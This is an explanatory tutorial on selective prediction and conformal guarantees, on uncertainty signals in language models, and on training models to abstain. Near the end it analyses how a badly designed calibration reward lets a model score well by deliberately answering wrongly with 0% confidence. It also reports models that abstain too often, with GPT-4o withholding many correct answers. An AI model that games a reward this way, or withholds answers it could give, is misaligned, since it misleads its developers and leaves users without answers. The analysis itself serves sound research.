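Many systems must either give a single answer or abstain. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) shows how to set a threshold for such a system so that its selective risk, the error rate on the inputs it answers, stays below a target with high probability.

Their method starts with a single threshold, fixed in advance. Suppose the model accepts 300 independent calibration cases at this threshold and gets all of them right. If its true error rate on accepted cases were b, the probability of no errors would be (1 − b)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% at b = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 0.99%. A higher error rate would produce no errors less than 5% of the time, so about 1% is a 95% upper confidence limit on the true error rate.

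If the model makes k errors in m accepted cases, the upper limit is the value of b that solves

Σ_{j=0}^{k} C(m, j) bʲ (1 − b)^(m−j) = 0.05,

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of m. The left-hand side is the probability of k or fewer errors. With three errors in 300, the observed rate is 1% and the limit is about 2.6%.

Trying several thresholds makes this limit less reliable. Suppose a developer tests 20 thresholds, each with a 5% chance that its limit is too low. If the tests were independent, the chance that at least one limit is too low would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The thresholds are actually tested on many of the same cases, which makes the chance smaller, but it can still be well above 5%.

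The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% among the tests, which leaves 0.25% for each of the 20. The limit for 300 accepted cases without an error then rises from 1% to 2%, and getting it back to 1% takes about 600 such cases.

Geifman and El-Yaniv test fewer thresholds by halving the range of candidates at each step. With 5,000 calibration images, they need 13 tests. They set the allowed chance of failure at 0.1% and evaluated the method on networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

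| Target error rate | CIFAR-10: answered | CIFAR-10: wrong among answered | ImageNet: answered | ImageNet: wrong among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.5% | 25.9% | 1.6% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.9% | 48.8% | 4.7% |

The test error stayed below the target each time, but on ImageNet a 2% target meant withholding about three answers in four.

The paper's reported error limits look too low, however. For a 1% target on CIFAR-10, about 3,900 calibration images passed the threshold, with about 31 errors among them. From these counts, the formula gives an error limit of about 1.3% at 99.9% confidence, even before correcting for trying several thresholds, but the paper reports 0.99%. The error rate on test images was 0.92%, which met the target, but the calibration data don't support 99.9% confidence in a 1% limit.

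*Learn then Test* is a more general method. For each setting, it tests the hypothesis that the error rate is above the target, and it keeps the settings for which it rejects this hypothesis after a correction such as Bonferroni's. A setting can include several numbers, such as one threshold that limits false alarms from a detector of unfamiliar inputs and another that limits how often the right answer is missing from the prediction set.

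Testing the thresholds in a fixed order avoids dividing the 5% among them. The developer starts with a strict threshold and lowers it step by step, stopping before the first one whose upper limit on the error rate exceeds the target. This procedure can choose a bad threshold only if it approves the first one whose true error rate is too high, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The starting threshold has to accept enough cases, because ten answers without an error still give an upper limit of 26%.

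### Three promises that are easy to confuse

If a model answers only 100 of 1,000 cases and gets 40 of those answers wrong, its error rate is 4% over all cases, but its selective risk, the error rate among the cases it answers, is 40%. A guarantee that limits only the error rate over all cases can therefore allow a large share of the model's answers to be wrong.

*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) describes a method that can limit the error rate over all cases. With 999 calibration cases and a 5% target, the developer chooses the lowest threshold at which at most 49 of them get a wrong answer. The method counts the new case as an error in advance, so the calculated rate is at most (49 + 1)/1,000 = 5%. The proof requires that raising the threshold never increases the loss, which holds here because a higher threshold can only remove wrong answers.

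The error rate among answered cases can rise as the threshold increases. If 2 of 40 answers are wrong, the rate is 5%. If a higher threshold removes ten correct answers, 2 of the remaining 30 are wrong and the rate rises to 6.7%. The original version of conformal risk control loses its guarantee in such cases.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) corrects the target error rate by estimating how much the result depends on any single calibration case. With an ImageNet classifier, 1,000 calibration images and a 10% target, the correction was only 0.6 percentage points. It raised accuracy on the images the classifier answered from just below 90% to just above 90%.

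Learn then Test was more cautious in the same experiment, partly because it limits the chance that an unlucky calibration sample produces a bad threshold, whereas risk control limits only the average error over many samples. Angelopoulos also estimates the correction by resampling the calibration data, but has not yet proved that this estimate is reliable. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes an alternative that replaces each case's loss with the largest loss it would have at any stricter threshold. This restores the guarantee for small samples but can make the threshold stricter than necessary.

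Even a low error rate among answered cases can hide a badly served group, as in this example.

| | Cases | Answered | Wrong | Error over all cases | Error among answered cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large group | 900 | 600 | 12 | 1.3% | 2% |
| Small group | 100 | 60 | 18 | 18% | 30% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 660 | 30 | 3% | 4.5% |

A 5% limit on errors can hold both over all cases and among the answered ones even when three in ten answers for a small group are wrong. Prediction sets have the same problem. Angelopoulos and Bates describe sets with exactly 90% coverage overall that always contain the right answer for 90% of people and never contain it for the other 10%.

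The solution is to calibrate each group separately, which takes more data. With a 10% target, conformal prediction needs at least nine calibration cases per group. With fewer, the required rank is higher than the number of cases, so the prediction set has to include every possible answer. To show that the error rate among answered cases is below 1%, the developer needs about 300 answered cases from each group, with no errors among them.

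A clinic may also want its sets to contain the right answer for 95% of patients with cancer and 95% of healthy patients. It doesn't know whether a new patient has cancer, so it compares the score for "cancer" with a cut-off calculated from past patients with cancer, and the score for "healthy" with one calculated from past healthy patients.

*A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that a guarantee for each possible input is impossible without further assumptions. Someone therefore has to decide in advance which groups of inputs the guarantee should hold for.

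### What shift does to the guarantee

These proofs assume that new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases, and most of the selective-risk limits also assume independence. When the population changes, the guaranteed error rate may no longer hold.

Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a model that predicts diseases from MRI scans. Half of the calibration patients are infants and half are adults, but in use 95% are adults. Suppose the chosen cut-off covers 98% of infants and 82% of adults. Coverage is then 90% on the calibration mix but about 83% in use (0.05 × 98% + 0.95 × 82%).

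*Weighted conformal prediction* corrects for this by giving each calibration case a weight equal to its input's frequency in use divided by its frequency in calibration. Each infant gets a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, and each adult gets 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. The cut-off is then the score at or below which 90% of the total weight lies, where the total includes the new case's weight. This restores the 90% guarantee, provided that only the inputs have changed and the weights are right.

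Unequal weights make the sample less informative. The *effective sample size* is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For 500 infants and 500 adults, this is 1,000²/1,810, so the 1,000 weighted cases are about as informative as 550 equally weighted ones. The developer also usually has to estimate the weights. No weighting can make calibration images taken only in daytime represent the night, and weights based on inputs don't help when the same input now leads to a different outcome.

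When data drift slowly, a developer can give recent cases more weight. Angelopoulos and Bates cite a theorem that coverage is at least 1 − α − 2 Σ_i w_i ε_i. Here w_i is the share of the weight on calibration case i, and ε_i is the total variation distance between the distributions of that case and the new one. Suppose half the cases in a large, equally weighted sample predate a change, and each of those has a distance of 0.2. The guaranteed coverage then falls by 2 × 0.5 × 0.2, from 90% to 70%. Dropping the older half restores the 90% guarantee but leaves half as many cases.

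In practice, nobody knows these distances. Angelopoulos and Bates used a moving window of recent cases to predict temperatures in a dataset where conditions changed abruptly. Coverage recovered quickly after the change and was better than when all past cases had equal weight, but they couldn't calculate a formal guarantee. Even without a change in the population, nearby times and places have similar weather, so the cases aren't exchangeable. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) therefore aims for the usual coverage minus an allowance for the lack of exchangeability.

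*Adaptive conformal inference* adjusts its error target after each outcome. With a long-run target of 10%, for example, it might lower its working target by 0.9 percentage points after each miss, which makes later prediction sets larger, and raise it by 0.1 points after each success. One miss then offsets nine successes. If the working target falls to zero, the method returns every possible answer and can't miss, so the target rises again. If it rises to 100%, the method returns an empty set, which always misses, so the target falls again. Because the working target stays within these limits, give or take one step, the long-run share of misses approaches 10% under any kind of shift, including a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes.

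This guarantee covers only the average over time. After a sudden change, the method may miss the true outcome many times in a row and then compensate with sets too large to be useful. It also needs outcomes to arrive promptly, so it would suit a navigation app better than a clinic that waits weeks for biopsy results. An alarm based on conformal martingales can signal when to recalibrate, but it doesn't restore the guarantee.

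### Guaranteed abstention in language models

A language model can produce too many possible answers to list in a prediction set, so researchers often apply these methods to the decision to answer or abstain. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) gives finite-sample guarantees on how often the model answers and how often its answers are right. Across six datasets, an average of 75.0% of its answers were right, the highest among the methods compared. A guaranteed error rate can still be high, and a model with a weak confidence signal may have to withhold most of its answers to meet a strict target.

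Another approach is to make the answer less specific. According to *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) proposed a method that chooses the most specific claim that still meets a correctness guarantee. For example, a model that can't support "born on 3 March 1912" might say "born in 1912" or "born in the early twentieth century". *Entropy Alone is Insufficient* uses a simpler method, tuning an acceptance threshold on held-out questions, and explicitly claims no conformal guarantee for the resulting error rate.

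The error rate can rise sharply when questions come from a new source, as it did for the filters that Terven and colleagues calibrated on trivia questions. The table compares two of these filters, each of which released an answer only if the answer's estimated probability of being correct was above 65%.

| Filter | Wrong among released answers, trivia | Wrong among released answers, new questions |
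|---|---|---|
| The model's own confidence, recalibrated | 23.0% | 63.2% |
| A separately trained checker | 16.2% | 45.7% |

These filters aren't conformal, but a conformal threshold set on the trivia questions would have no guarantee on the new questions either. A developer who expects a new kind of question needs labelled examples of that kind to set a new threshold.

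## Reading uncertainty from language models

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it acts as a classifier whose classes are the tokens in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000, and the softmax gives each a probability. The scores described for ordinary classifiers therefore work on language models too. But they measure confidence in the next token, while the user wants to know whether the finished answer is true.

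### Why token probability isn't the probability of truth

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia writes "Canberra" 45% of the time, "It's Canberra" 30%, "The capital is Canberra" 15% and "Sydney" 10%. The most probable wording has a probability of only 45%, even though the model names the right city 90% of the time.

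Longer answers also tend to have lower probabilities. If an answer has ten tokens with a probability of 90% each, its total probability is only 35%. Researchers often correct for length with *perplexity*, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Perplexity is 1.11 in this example, and would be the same for a hundred such tokens. It doesn't correct for probability being spread over different wordings of the same answer.

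Even the 90% for Canberra only measures how often the model writes that answer. If the training text often repeats a misconception, the model may write it with high probability.

Further training, after a model has learned to imitate text, can also change its probabilities. Suppose a model is choosing between two answers, and the first is right in 60% of such cases and the second in the other 40%. If training gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a model that gives the first answer with probability q earns 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q points on average. This is highest at q = 1, so training pushes the probability of the first answer towards 100%, although it is right only 60% of the time.

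Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, found that OpenAI's GPT-4o was so overconfident that it needed a temperature of 4.1 before its probabilities matched its accuracy (*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, 2026). At that temperature, two answers with probabilities of 99% and 1% become 75% and 25%. They didn't test GPT-4o before its later training, so the result doesn't show what caused the overconfidence.

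Token probabilities can still rank answers well. Chen, Didisheim and Somoza (2026), in *Out of the Black Box*, found that predictions were more accurate when the token probabilities had lower entropy, which indicates higher confidence. In the DeepMind study, the probability of the chosen option separated GPT-4o's right and wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.90, but only 0.62 for Google's Gemma 3 27B. Both models answered four-option questions with a single digit. Free-text answers are harder to score this way because the same answer can be worded differently.

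### Asking the model about its own answer

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues studied *P(True)*, the probability that a model gives to the word "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is true or false. In their version, the model first generated several candidate answers and then judged one of them. Because the judgement is a single token, the method also avoids the problem of different wordings.

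Terven and colleagues used a simpler version on Qwen3-14B, in which the prompt contains only the question and one answer. They calculated P(True) as 1/(1 + e^−z), where z is the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False". With logits of 3 and 1, for example, z is 2 and P(True) is 88%. They then calibrated the score by Platt scaling on 500 questions with known answers.

They also trained a checker, a copy of the same model with a small set of added weights, on 8,000 answers marked right or wrong. They tested the checker and calibrated P(True) as filters at confidence thresholds of 65% and 85%. The checker released answers to an average of 30.9% of the trivia questions, and calibrated P(True) released 20.2%. The checker's released answers were also wrong less often, at 14.5% against 23.0% when pooled over both thresholds. The untrained judgement therefore did not use all the available evidence,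 although both filters did much worse on new questions.

*Stated confidence* is a number or phrase that the model writes when someone asks how sure it is. It requires no access to probabilities, so it works with any commercial model. Kumaran and colleagues showed each of four models its own answer and asked it to choose one of ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". For all four, the labels separated right from wrong answers less well than the calibrated token probabilities did. Terven and colleagues cite earlier work in which stated confidence was often too high and some ways of asking for it helped more than others.

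Labels also create ties, and as with Predictor A, no threshold can separate right answers from wrong ones that share a label.

### Comparing several answers to the same question

Another approach is to have the model answer the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and measure how much the answers agree. *Semantic entropy*, which Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, groups the answers by meaning, so "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" count as the same answer. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) describes the procedure.

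1. Generate several answers to the same question, for example ten.
2. Use a second model to check whether one answer follows from another. Put two answers in the same group if each follows from the other.
3. Calculate each group's share p, either by counting answers or by adding their probabilities.
4. Calculate the entropy, −Σ p log p.

Suppose a model is asked ten times where a little-known physicist was born. Six answers mean Vienna, three mean Graz and one means Linz. With logarithms to base 2, the semantic entropy is

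−(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.44 + 0.52 + 0.33 ≈ 1.30 bits.

If all ten answers were worded differently but meant Vienna, the entropy over the exact texts would be 3.32 bits and the semantic entropy would be 0.

But if the physicist was born in Salzburg, ten answers of "Vienna" also give a semantic entropy of 0. The method can catch *confabulations*, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next, but not errors that the model repeats every time, such as a misconception from its training text. Generating a hundred answers wouldn't help, because they would all come from the same weights. Low semantic entropy shows that an answer is stable, but finding out how often stable answers are true requires checking them against an outside source.

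High entropy can also be a false alarm. Vipulanandan and colleagues asked a model ten times which oil producer is a close ally of the United States. It answered Saudi Arabia five times and Russia, Iran, Kuwait, Qatar and Iraq once each. Kuwait and Qatar are also close allies, so some of this variation arises because the question has several acceptable answers.

For the same ten answers, the entropy depends heavily on how the shares are calculated. Counting appearances gives Saudi Arabia a 50% share, and the entropy is 2.16 bits. The researchers instead added the probability of "Saudi Arabia", 58%, once for each of its five appearances. After the shares are rescaled to total 100%, Saudi Arabia has 89%, and the entropy is only 0.75 bits. This method counts an answer's probability twice, because more probable answers also appear more often. If each distinct answer's probability is added only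 once, Saudi Arabia has 61%, and the entropy is 1.80 bits. A threshold chosen for one method therefore can't be used with another.

### Testing whether the probabilities are stable

Vipulanandan and colleagues, who work at the University of Miami, add a step that asks how much each answer's probability would change under a small disturbance. They represent the probabilities as a wave function, the object that describes a system in quantum physics, and use the standard equations for small disturbances to estimate an instability u for each answer. The disturbance is purely mathematical, so the language model doesn't need to run again. They then replace each probability p with the value r that maximizes

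−log(r² + (1 − r)²) − (λ/u) · KL(r‖p),

where KL measures how far r has moved from p, and λ sets how strongly to penalize the move. The first term is highest at r = 0.5. An unstable probability therefore moves towards 50%, while a stable one stays close to its original value.

The last step groups the answers by meaning and calculates the *Rényi entropy*, −log Σ p², instead of using the usual formula. In the oil example, the result is 0.43 bits, compared with a semantic entropy of 0.75 bits. The decrease comes from the change of formula. The Rényi entropy of the unadjusted shares is 0.34 bits, so taking the uncertainty of the probabilities into account raised the entropy. The paper instead attributes the decrease to that adjustment.

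The researchers ran 116 experiments on question-answering and arithmetic problems, using models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Their method beat semantic entropy and P(True) more often than it lost to them, but a count of wins doesn't show how large the improvements were. The researchers acknowledge that much larger models might behave differently. The method also requires token probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

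Ten samples may also miss some of a model's possible answers. An answer with a 10% probability is missing from about 35% of batches of ten. According to Finance.ua's *Ученые разработали метод, который может научить ИИ говорить «я не знаю»*, a news report in Russian, the Miami team also uses a statistical estimate of the probability of answers that haven't appeared yet.

*Inv-Entropy* (2025) varies the question instead and measures how much the questions that lead to the same answer differ. It needs no token probabilities, so it works on closed models. But if a misconception leads the model to give the same wrong answer to every version of a question, comparing the answers still won't reveal the error.

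### Reading the internal activations

A *probe* is a small model that predicts something from a language model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. To build one for detecting errors, a developer runs the language model on questions with known answers, stores the activations and trains the probe to tell right answers from wrong ones. Running the probe adds almost no computation. Vipulanandan and colleagues write that one such probe, a logistic regression on the last layer's activations, performs well on questions like those in its training data and poorly on others.

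Larger probes are still small compared with the language model. *Truth from uncertainty*, an article from MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi, describes "uncertainty heads" with 10 to 20 million parameters. The researchers say these heads perform about as well as much larger models trained to score answers.

Activations don't always contain more evidence about truth than the output does. Kumaran and colleagues trained linear probes on Gemma 3 27B's activations just before it answered. The probes explained 58% of the variation in the model's calibrated token probability and 39% of the variation in its stated confidence. But the activations separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 for the token probability. A probe may therefore predict a model's confidence well without showing whether that confidence is justified.

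Researchers at POSTECH, a university in South Korea, used a language model's activations to estimate uncertainty from ambiguous questions separately from uncertainty due to missing knowledge. According to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *챗GPT는 왜 자신 있게 틀릴까* (2026), they extracted a vector that summarizes what the model has learned from the examples in its prompt, and based both estimates on it. They tested the method by varying the ambiguity of the data and the model's lack of knowledge independently, and reported consistent results on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Such a method could help a system decide whether to ask the user for clarification or look up the answer.

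### Applying out-of-distribution scores to text

*From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) adapts two scores, originally used to detect unfamiliar images, to language models. The method builds on the fact that a language model's last layer is a linear classifier over tokens. For each token, this layer computes a logit by multiplying the features z by the token's weight vector w and adding a bias b.

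The first score, fDBD, is the one that Shin and Kim compared with CANARY on image classifiers. It measures how far the features would have to move before another token became the most probable. For the chosen token c and an alternative a, this distance is approximately

|(w_c − w_a) · z + (b_c − b_a)| / ‖w_c − w_a‖,

which is the difference between the two logits divided by the length of the difference between their weight vectors. If the logits differ by 3 and the weight vectors by 1.5, the distance is 2. The method averages the distances to many alternatives, divides by the distance between z and the average training features, and then averages over all the tokens in the answer. A low value is a warning.

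The second score, NCI, measures how closely the features point in the direction of the chosen token's weight vector. Both scores need the average features of the training data, which developers rarely publish. Liu and colleagues replace this average with the point where the logits are as close to equal as possible. In a model whose last layer has no biases, that point is zero.

On commonsense questions answered by Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, perplexity separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.632, compared with 0.661 for NCI and 0.692 for fDBD. fDBD still reached 0.686 when it compared the chosen token with only the most probable alternative, so the other alternatives added little. NCI and fDBD need only one answer and no further training, which makes them attractive for long reasoning, where ten valid solutions may look quite different. But even fDBD ranked the wrong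 answer above the right one in about three in ten pairs.

The improvement is consistent with the earlier argument that detecting unfamiliar inputs and predicting errors are separate tasks. Liu and colleagues tested how well the scores predicted wrong answers, but both scores measure how clearly the model chose each token. A model can choose every token by a large margin even when it is repeating a familiar misconception.

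The Decoder's *When language models hallucinate they leave spilled energy in their own math* describes a method from Sapienza University of Rome that also needs no training. It looks for traces of hallucination in the model's computations and reportedly works better on new tasks than earlier methods.

### Evidence that models use their confidence

A confidence score that a researcher calculates may have no effect on what the model does. Kumaran and colleagues therefore ran a four-phase study to test whether a model's confidence affects whether it abstains.

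1. The models answered 1,000 four-option questions with no way to abstain. The researchers recorded the probability of each chosen answer and the model's stated confidence.
2. The models received the same questions with abstention as a fifth option.
3. The researchers changed Gemma 3 27B's activations while it answered.
4. The researchers told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a given threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%.

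In the second phase, GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its confidence in the first phase predicted these abstentions far better than the difficulty or topic of the question. At 77% confidence, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain. Abstention fell gradually as confidence rose, and the fitted curve implies that GPT-4o still abstained about 27% of the time at 97% confidence.

The model used the signal inefficiently. Its accuracy rose from 63.7% when it had to answer every question to only 69.1% on the questions it chose to answer. Assuming it would have kept its earlier answers, about 60% of the answers it withheld were right. With an AUROC of 0.90, answering the same number of questions but choosing those with the highest token probability would have produced much higher accuracy. The prompt may explain some of the caution, because it included a false warning that some questions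 might have no right option.

For the third phase, the researchers took 25 questions that Gemma had answered correctly with high confidence and 25 that it had answered correctly with low confidence. They subtracted the model's average activations on the second group from those on the first. Adding this vector to the activations on new questions should make the model more confident, and subtracting it should make the model less so. This technique is called *activation steering*. Gemma abstained 28.2% of the time without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

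This shows that the direction in Gemma's activations affects abstention, but not that it represents only confidence. The researchers defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so the direction may also include a general tendency to choose the fifth option, abstaining. Their estimate that shifts in confidence explain 67% of the effect has the same problem, because their measure of confidence includes the probability of abstaining, which is almost the same as the outcome they are trying to explain.

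In the fourth phase, raising the threshold made the models abstain more often, but they didn't follow the instruction exactly. When GPT-4o's calibrated confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a stated threshold of only 46%. Gemma rarely abstained until the researchers reworded the prompt. They left out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it had abstained on only 4% of questions in the second phase. The study supports the view that some models use an internal confidence signal, but a developer can't assume that a model will apply a stated threshold accurately.

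Stated confidence and token probability each helped predict whether a model would abstain, even after accounting for the other, but stated confidence predicted correctness less well. A model's decision to abstain can therefore depend partly on a signal that is only weakly related to whether its answer is right.

### When a familiar name prevents abstention

In 2025, Anthropic researchers found a more specific mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They identified *features*, patterns of activity that correspond to recognizable concepts, and traced how these features affected one another. One group, which they called "can't answer" features, was active by default when a user asked a question. When the model recognized a well-known person or topic, other features suppressed this group, which allowed the model to answer.

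When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model didn't recognize the name. Its "can't answer" features stayed active, and it said it didn't know. When they asked about Michael Jordan, the "known answer" features suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered basketball. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport.

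The mechanism can fail because the model can recognize a name without knowing the requested fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. The question resembled others that the model could answer. A classifier can similarly make a wrong prediction on a familiar input.

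This account is incomplete. Activating the "unknown name" features didn't make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan, and the researchers often had to change features by much more than their normal range to see an effect. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* reports that Ferrando and colleagues found similar features in a small Google model and confirmed their effect by changing them, though only in English. Their result makes it less likely that the mechanism is specific to Claude.

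### Comparing accuracy, access and computation

The table compares the signals using results from Kumaran and colleagues, Terven and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues. They used different questions and models, so the figures show how each signal performed in one setting and can't be used to rank the signals.

| Signal | Access needed | Extra computation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Token probabilities | Almost none | AUROC 0.62 on Gemma 3 27B and 0.90 on GPT-4o |
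| Calibrated P(True) | Logits for two tokens | One short pass | 20% of trivia questions answered by Qwen3-14B, with 23% of those answers wrong |
| Trained checker | Weights and marked answers | Training and one short pass | 31% answered by Qwen3-14B, with 14.5% wrong |
| Stated confidence | Text only | One short reply | Less informative than token probability on all four models |
| Semantic entropy by counting | Text only | About ten answers and the comparisons between them | Not tested in these three studies |
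| Linear probe | Activations and marked answers | Training, then almost none | AUROC 0.59 on Gemma 3 27B |
| fDBD | Activations and last-layer weights | Little | AUROC 0.69 on Llama-3.2-3B, against 0.63 for perplexity |

Of these models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 were released in 2024, and Gemma 3 and Qwen3 in 2025. None is nearly as capable as the strongest models of 2026, so developers should measure each signal again on the model they use.

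Stated confidence is the signal that takes the least computation to try when a closed model returns only text. Semantic entropy is also worth testing if generating ten answers per question is practical. If the service returns token probabilities, calibrated P(True) adds little computation. Developers who control the model and have thousands of answers marked right or wrong can train a checker or a probe, but they need to test it on questions from a different source.

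Combining uncertainty signals helps most when they miss different errors. A misconception can lead a model to repeat the same wrong answer across samples and also assign it a high P(True). Checking the answer against a reliable document is more likely to reveal the error.

### When an answer contradicts a supplied document

Terven and colleagues cite a distinction between *factuality* errors, which conflict with facts about the world, and *faithfulness* errors, which conflict with the text or instructions given to the model. Many systems have the model answer from a supplied document, and these systems can make either kind of error.

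Suppose a shop allows returns within 14 days, and a customer asks its chatbot how long they have to return an item. The chatbot has the policy in its prompt, but if 30 days is common in its training text, it might answer "30 days" in all ten samples. The semantic entropy is then 0, and the token probabilities and stated confidence may be high. P(True) won't help either if the checking prompt contains only the question and the answer, as it did in the tests by Terven and colleagues, because the model can't check the answer against the policy.

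The more direct check compares the answer with the document.

1. Split the answer into separate claims, such as "customers can return goods" and "the limit is 30 days".
2. Find the passages that deal with each claim.
3. Use a model that checks entailment to decide whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither.
4. Correct or withhold any claim that the passage contradicts, and mark any that it doesn't support.

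An entailment model, the kind used to group answers for semantic entropy, can also compare each claim with a retrieved document instead of with other answers, so it can catch an error that the language model repeats every time. This check can fail if the search returns the wrong passage, if the entailment model makes a mistake, or if the claim depends on several passages together, such as one that sets a limit of 14 days and another that extends it to 30 days in December.

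A developer can also ask the same question with and without the document. If the chatbot answers "30 days" both times although the document says 14, the document probably isn't affecting the answer. If the answer changes to 14 days when the document is included, the document had an effect. This test requires a second answer and is informative only when the document differs from what the model would otherwise write.

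An answer can be faithful to the supplied document and still be false. If the shop changed its limit to 30 days last week but gave the system the old policy, the answer "14 days" would mislead the customer, yet it would pass even a perfect entailment check because it matches the document. The system can catch this error only if it has the current policy. When two supplied documents disagree, the system should show the user both limits or pass the question to a member of staff.

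## Training models to abstain

Most confidence scores are a by-product of training that rewards only right answers. Developers can instead train a model to withhold answers or lower its confidence when it is likely to be wrong. This can improve the signal itself, which choosing a better threshold can't do. The main risk is that the model learns to abstain too often, because abstaining is much easier to learn than solving problems.

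### Changing how a classifier trains

In 2019, Geifman and El-Yaniv proposed *SelectiveNet*, a classifier with a *reject head*. This extra output gives each image a number g between 0 and 1, where 1 means "answer" and 0 means "abstain". The network minimizes

Σ gᵢ × lossᵢ / Σ gᵢ + λ × max(0, target coverage − actual coverage)².

Suppose four images have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0, and the head gives them scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0.2. The first term is then 1.0/3.2 = 0.31, below the ordinary average of 0.65, so rejecting the hard image reduces this term. The second term penalizes the network for answering too few cases, since otherwise it could accept only the easiest image. Another output classifies every image, so the shared layers keep learning from the rejected ones.

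In *Towards Better Selective Classification* (2023), Leo Feng and colleagues took networks trained with SelectiveNet and similar methods, ignored their learned abstention signals and ranked cases by maximum softmax probability (MSP) instead. This worked better, which suggests that the training had produced a better classifier rather than a better way to reject. A likely reason is that a network makes few errors on its training images by the end of training, so the reject head has few errors to learn from. MSP from the same network is therefore a useful baseline for any trained reject head.

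*Outlier exposure*, which Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2018, adds a loss on a collection of unfamiliar images during training. This loss is the average of −log p over all the classes, multiplied by a weight, where p is the probability the network gives a class. With ten classes, the average is lowest (2.30) when each class gets 10%, and it rises to 4.68 if one class gets 95% and the others share the rest equally. The network learns to be uncertain on these images, but it may not be uncertain on unfamiliar images of other kinds.

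In 2026, researchers at KAIST in South Korea described a warm-up in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that changes the training schedule but not the loss. Before training on real data, the network trains on random noise with random labels. There is no pattern to learn, so the network minimizes its average loss by giving every class the same probability. Ordinary training then starts with low confidence on all inputs instead of arbitrary high confidence. The researchers report that confidence then matched accuracy better and was lower on unfamiliar images.

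The warm-up doesn't require a collection of unfamiliar images, but it should be tested on close look-alikes, because the noise penalty used by Hein and colleagues helped little with those. Outlier exposure and the warm-up change only the confidence score, so the developer still has to set a threshold.

### Teaching a language model to say "I don't know"

The simplest method for language models is to train them on examples of expressing uncertainty. *R-Tuning* (Zhang et al., 2024) builds these examples from the model's own mistakes.

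1. Ask the model questions with known answers.
2. Mark each question by whether the model got it right.
3. Train the model on the correct answers, adding "I am sure" to those it got right and "I am unsure" to the others.

The labels are noisy if the model answers each question only once. A question that it gets right 40% of the time has a 40% chance of being labeled "I am sure". The labels can also go out of date as training changes what the model knows.

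In *SelectLLM*, Mao, Durand and colleagues (2026) instead build selective prediction into fine-tuning. They optimize the model's performance on the questions it answers, much as SelectiveNet does for images. They report that the model abstained better than standard baselines on three question sets while its accuracy stayed high.

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own responses, so it doesn't need examples. It writes several responses to each question, a grader scores them, and training makes the responses with above-average scores more likely. If right answers earn points and errors lose none, abstaining never scores higher than guessing. *TruthRL*, a method by Wei and colleagues, gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. By Chow's formula, the threshold for answering is (1 − 0)/(1 − (−1)) = 0.5.

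Terven and colleagues compared a three-way reward of this kind with a reward for right answers only. Under a scoring rule that penalized errors, Qwen3-14B scored 0.167 points more per trivia question when trained with the three-way reward than when trained with the other. This supports the argument that grading affects guessing, although the test used much the same scoring rule as the training.

### Rewarding honest confidence

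Another approach has the model state its confidence c in each answer and rewards it for both correct answers and accurate confidence. Damani and colleagues' version, *RLCR* (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the Brier score, which is the squared difference between c and that 1 or 0. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − c)², and a wrong one earns −c².

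If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − c)²] − (1 − p)c² = 2pc − c² = p² − (c − p)².

The last term is zero only when c = p, so the reward is highest when the model states its true probability of being right. The reward is then p², which rises with p, so more accurate answers also increase the reward.

The reward must include the point for a right answer, because without it a model can get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. The expected reward under honest confidence is then −p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the answer is right, and this reaches its maximum of zero when p is 0. If the point is included but the Brier penalty counts double, the expected reward is p(2p − 1). This is negative when p is between 0 and 0.5, so on hard questions a model still scores better by giving a deliberately wrong answer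 with 0% confidence.

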